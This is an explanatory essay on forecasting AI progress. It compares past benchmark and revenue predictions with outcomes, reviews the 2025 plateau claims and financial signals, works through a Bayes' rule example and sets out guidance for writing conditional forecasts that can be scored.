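| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

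The first column includes results from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open, so some forecasters started from lower scores.

These forecasters were fairly good at predicting benchmarks and bad at predicting revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to that number, they would have predicted nearly $22 billion, which removes about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from expecting revenue to grow two- or threefold when it grew almost fivefold. They underestimated growth despite being unusually optimistic. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

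Experts on another panel were too pessimistic about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and earlier models had together already solved three of them. The experts still underestimated progress, but by less than the five-year gap suggests.

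Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, do not seem to have a clear advantage here. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament with 169 people in 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

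Optimistic forecasts have also missed, and a single forecast can be too high on capability and valuation but too low on revenue. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development within about two years. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was slightly too low, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. For 2026, the scenario predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic had passed the revenue figure by July but closed its first day of trading at about half that valuation.

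Individual predictions from 2024 and 2025 were often far more optimistic than that. *2025 in AI predictions* judges that most of the predictions it collected about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, but the best score was about 37%. The sceptic Gary Marcus, by contrast, correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of ten difficult tasks. The collection is not a fair sample, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make memorable predictions about the near future.

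The results for 2026 have mostly beaten expectations so far. Cotra's median forecasts for the end of the year, published in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence, were 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a time horizon of 24 hours and combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The index had reached 174 by November, and METR put the time horizon at about a working week. Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $80 billion in October and OpenAI's expected $36 billion for the year already exceed $110 billion together. Progress on practical tasks was less even. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found in August that AI still could not organize a wedding, although milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted.

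### The plateau claims of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This*, argued that developers had stopped building more powerful models and were now refining the ones they had. He argued that benchmark scores were still rising but the large practical improvements had ended. University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* found the claimed improvements unspectacular. Bill Gates had already said in 2023 that this kind of AI had "reached a plateau" (Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*).

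The claims had some support for a few months, because the capabilities index barely moved between August and mid-November. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record by nearly three points, and GPT-5.2 Pro added two more on 11 December. Five days later, Chatham House wrote that language models were "hitting a performance plateau" and linked this to fears of a bubble. The record has since risen by 19 points in eleven months. That is faster than the usual 14 a year, even if a few of the points come from Epoch AI's new scoring method.

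The best arguments for a slowdown were more careful. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips for another hundredfold increase. Reinforcement learning was also extremely inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. During 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for strong general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

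These arguments identified real limits on particular methods, but the forecasts were wrong because developers found other ways to improve their models. The 80,000 Hours article had allowed for this, noting that companies had repeatedly found something new to scale when an old approach ran out. A forecaster who knows why one method will stop working still needs to estimate how soon researchers will find another.

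### How money misleads forecasters

AI developers need money to improve their models, but better models also bring in money. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had over $500 million in run-rate revenue by September 2025, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Customers were paying for abilities the model already had, so a forecaster who judged the effect of money by how Anthropic's revenue and capabilities rose together would overestimate how much an extra dollar improves a model.

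Companies' actual spending also differs from what they announce. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. S&P Global expects developers to delay or abandon some planned data centres. Company plans can also understate how much will be built. Fitzgerald notes that Meta has agreed to pay only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the data centres from 2028 and 2029. The rest of the building cost need not appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

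The same spending can also buy less compute than before. Between March and August 2026, analysts raised their forecasts for 2027 sales of Micron's main type of memory chip by 50%. They raised their profit forecasts even more, which S&P Global (2026) links to higher prices. Under Goldman Sachs's published assumptions, an advanced Nvidia chip and its share of the server cost $80,500 and use 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overheads. A building for that much power costs about $54,000, and the power supply another $9,000. At these prices, $1 billion pays for about 7,000 chips. If higher memory prices raised the cost of the chip and server by 20%, the same money would pay for about 6,300, or 10% fewer.

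The same assumptions, which imply a cost of about $40 billion per gigawatt, let us check whether two forecasts are compatible. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by 2030. That growth would cost roughly $2.2 trillion, but analysts expect five companies alone to invest $5.8 trillion between 2025 and 2030. Replacement chips, warehouses and higher prices could account for some of the difference, but one of the two forecasts is probably wrong by a wide margin.

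Different lags can make two unrelated changes look connected. Vanguard's figures show capital expenditure falling 3% in 2023, and the record on the capabilities index rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024. This doesn't show that even a small cut stops progress, because models released in 2023 reflected spending from 2021 and 2022, when capital expenditure grew by 35% and 21%. Chips can also sit unused after a company has paid for them. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that his company could ship "significantly more" but worried whether customers would install the chips on time (Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

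Forecasters often treat one company's results as news about the whole sector. Much of the plateau debate, for example, was about GPT-5, a single company's product. Investors have become more careful to distinguish between individual companies and the sector. Between June and December 2025, the average correlation between the share prices of the large AI cloud companies fell from 80% to 20%, so by December a fall in one company's share price was weak evidence about the others.

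People also count the same news several times. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay from late 2025, lists low returns for businesses, no mass unemployment, no surge of new products, no sudden economic growth and unprofitable developers as signs of a bubble. Most of these would follow from the single fact that AI had not yet changed businesses much. The essay accepts that AI could transform the economy while its developers lose money, but also argues that a bubble would show that language models do not lead to general AI. The second claim does not follow, because competition could keep profits low however capable the models became. Replies pointed out that exponential growth looks small until late, and that OpenAI's revenue had grown about three-and-a-half-fold in a year and Anthropic's ninefold.

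Finally, forecasters have very few past booms to learn from. Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and compares this with peaks of 2–5% in earlier technology booms. That range is too wide to predict when spending will start to fall. Even if investment had collapsed after all four booms a forecaster had studied, someone who began with no opinion about how often this happens should still leave a 5% chance that the true rate of collapse is below 55%. Today's boom also differs from earlier ones. S&P Global finds that companies are investing more, relative to the wear on their existing assets, than at the dot-com peak, but that their financing is so far less fragile.

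### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a new signal should change a forecast. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × *p*/*q*.

Here *p* is the chance of seeing the signal if a slowdown is coming, and *q* is the chance of seeing it otherwise. If *p* and *q* are equal, even a dramatic signal should not change the forecast.

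The probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 30% chance of a marked slowdown, defined as the capabilities index rising by less than 7 points in 2028, half its recent pace. AI shares then fall sharply. The forecaster thinks such a fall is 50% likely if a slowdown is coming and 35% likely if not. The second figure is high because share prices fall for many other reasons.

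Of 1,000 situations like this one, 300 would precede a slowdown. Shares would fall in half of those, or 150, and in 245 of the other 700. A slowdown would therefore follow in 150 of the 395 cases in which shares fall, so the forecaster should raise the 30% only to 38%.

Cloud companies then cancel large orders for chips. The forecaster thinks this is 30% likely if a slowdown is coming and 5% likely otherwise. Cancellations therefore happen in 45 of the 150 slowdown cases and about 12 of the other 245. The chance of a slowdown is now 45 out of about 57, or 79%.

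The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | After the share-price fall | After the cancelled orders as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 79% |
| Starting chance of 10% | 14% | 49% |
| Starting chance of 50% | 59% | 90% |
| Share-price fall equally likely either way | 30% | 72% |
| Cancellations 15% likely without a slowdown | 38% | 55% |

Ignoring the share-price fall lowers the final answer only from 79% to 72%. The 5% matters far more and is the hardest input to estimate, because large AI chip buyers have not yet cancelled many orders in a downturn. A company might cancel because its building is late or because it has switched to another supplier's chips. Looking at total orders across all chip makers would correct for switching.

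The forecaster also has to estimate how likely the second signal is *given the first*. A fall in share prices makes it harder to raise money, so cancellations become more likely whether or not AI progress is about to slow. If the chances of cancellations after a share-price fall are 40% and 15%, instead of 30% and 5%, the final answer is 62%.

Counting related signals separately can cause even larger errors. Suppose share prices fall, credit spreads rise and analysts lower their price targets, all in response to one disappointing earnings report. Treating these as three independent signals, each 50% likely before a slowdown and 35% likely otherwise, would raise the forecast from 30% to 56%. If they contain only one piece of news, the forecast should rise only to 38%. Counting one set of cancelled orders twice, once from the chip maker's report and once from its customers', would produce a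 forecast of 96% instead of 79%.

The absence of bad news is also evidence. If shares fall but no orders are cancelled over the next few months, the forecast should drop from 38% to 31%, almost back to where it began. People who look for warning signs after a crash can easily forget this adjustment.

### Choosing indicators

The delay in this table is the time before a change appears in the published figures.

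| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | How it can mislead | Favours continued progress | Favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share prices | Expected profits | None | Interest rates and competition also move them | Prices fall but spending plans hold | Prices fall after several developers release weak models |
| Credit spreads | Risk of default | Days | Guarantees hide weak borrowers | Only weak borrowers pay more | Amazon and Alphabet also pay much more |
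| Capital-expenditure plans | Intended spending | Up to three months | Higher chip prices, late buildings | Plans grow faster than prices | Several companies cut plans for lack of money |
| Chip shipments | Compute sold | Three to six months | Chips may wait for a building | Compute sold keeps growing by about 25% a quarter | Two quarters without growth |
| Short-term chip rents | Spare compute | Weeks | Better chips also lower rents on old ones | Rents stay above long-contract prices | Rents fall below them |
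| Developers' revenue | What customers pay | Up to three months | Price cuts, start-ups spending investors' money | Firms outside AI pay more from their own earnings | Usage falls even as prices drop |
| Research compute | Capacity for experiments and training | Six months or more, if published | Idle chips can raise it after customers leave | It grows as fast as total compute | It shrinks while total compute grows |
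| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many tests | About a year | One release can hide a gap | Records stay in the expected range | Two records in a row fall below it |

The evidence from these eight indicators overlaps. Share prices and credit spreads mostly react to the same news. Spending plans, shipments and rents follow the same chips at different stages, and a shortage of money may affect them one after another over a year. A forecaster could reasonably use one indicator from each of these two groups and treat the rest as checks.

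Research compute would be the most useful of the eight because it is closest to what produces better models, but it is also the hardest to find figures for. Anthropic's prospectus gave spending on it for only half a year, and most other developers publish nothing comparable.

### Writing a conditional forecast that someone can score

"AI progress will survive a crash" is impossible to score. A better version names the condition, the outcome, the sources and the dates:

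If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together report less capital expenditure for 2027 than for 2026, what is the chance that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by at least 21 points between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029?

The two-year window allows time for lost spending to affect new models. The record would rise 28 points in two years at the recent pace and 14 at half that pace, so 21 is midway. Forecasters should also answer the same question assuming spending does not fall. The gap between the two answers may overstate the effect of money, as with conditional contracts in a prediction market, unless the condition includes a cause from outside AI, such as a large rise in interest rates.

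The question should specify whether capital expenditure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases. Epoch AI recalculates old scores, so both index readings should be looked up on the same day in the same version of the index. The question should also name a replacement measure in case Epoch AI stops publishing.

Leaving out such details has caused problems in past forecasts. Cotra's prediction that AI would probably not write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2026 was hard to judge. AI systems then proved more than a dozen open results, but several readers doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough for a journal. In the AI Digest survey, some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's own information.

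The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute later corrected the wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

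A common way to score a probability is the Brier score,

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that Ana gives an 80% chance of a 21-point rise if spending holds up and 45% if it falls, while Ben gives 80% and 75%. Ana thinks that money matters a great deal, and Ben thinks that it hardly matters. If spending holds up and the record rises enough, both score 0.04. Their answers for the other case never count, so the result says nothing about which of them was right about money.

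A less extreme condition would make a useful test more likely. Analysts expect capital expenditure to grow by about 42% in 2027, so "growth below 40%" might have close to an even chance of being met, though their forecasts have been too low for three years. Questions about single developers would also help, since a single developer is far more likely to lose funding than the whole sector is. But each question produces only one result, and a fair comparison of Ana and Ben would need dozens.

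Forecasters should also decide in advance how to combine those results. When the AI Futures Project averaged its predictions by category, progress was 58–66% of the expected pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, mainly because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule.

Asking the same people for forecasts repeatedly would show how they respond to financial news. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this kind of panel because it can separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. If a panel's forecasts of AI capability dropped after every fall in share prices and recovered a few months later, its members would be giving those falls too much weight.
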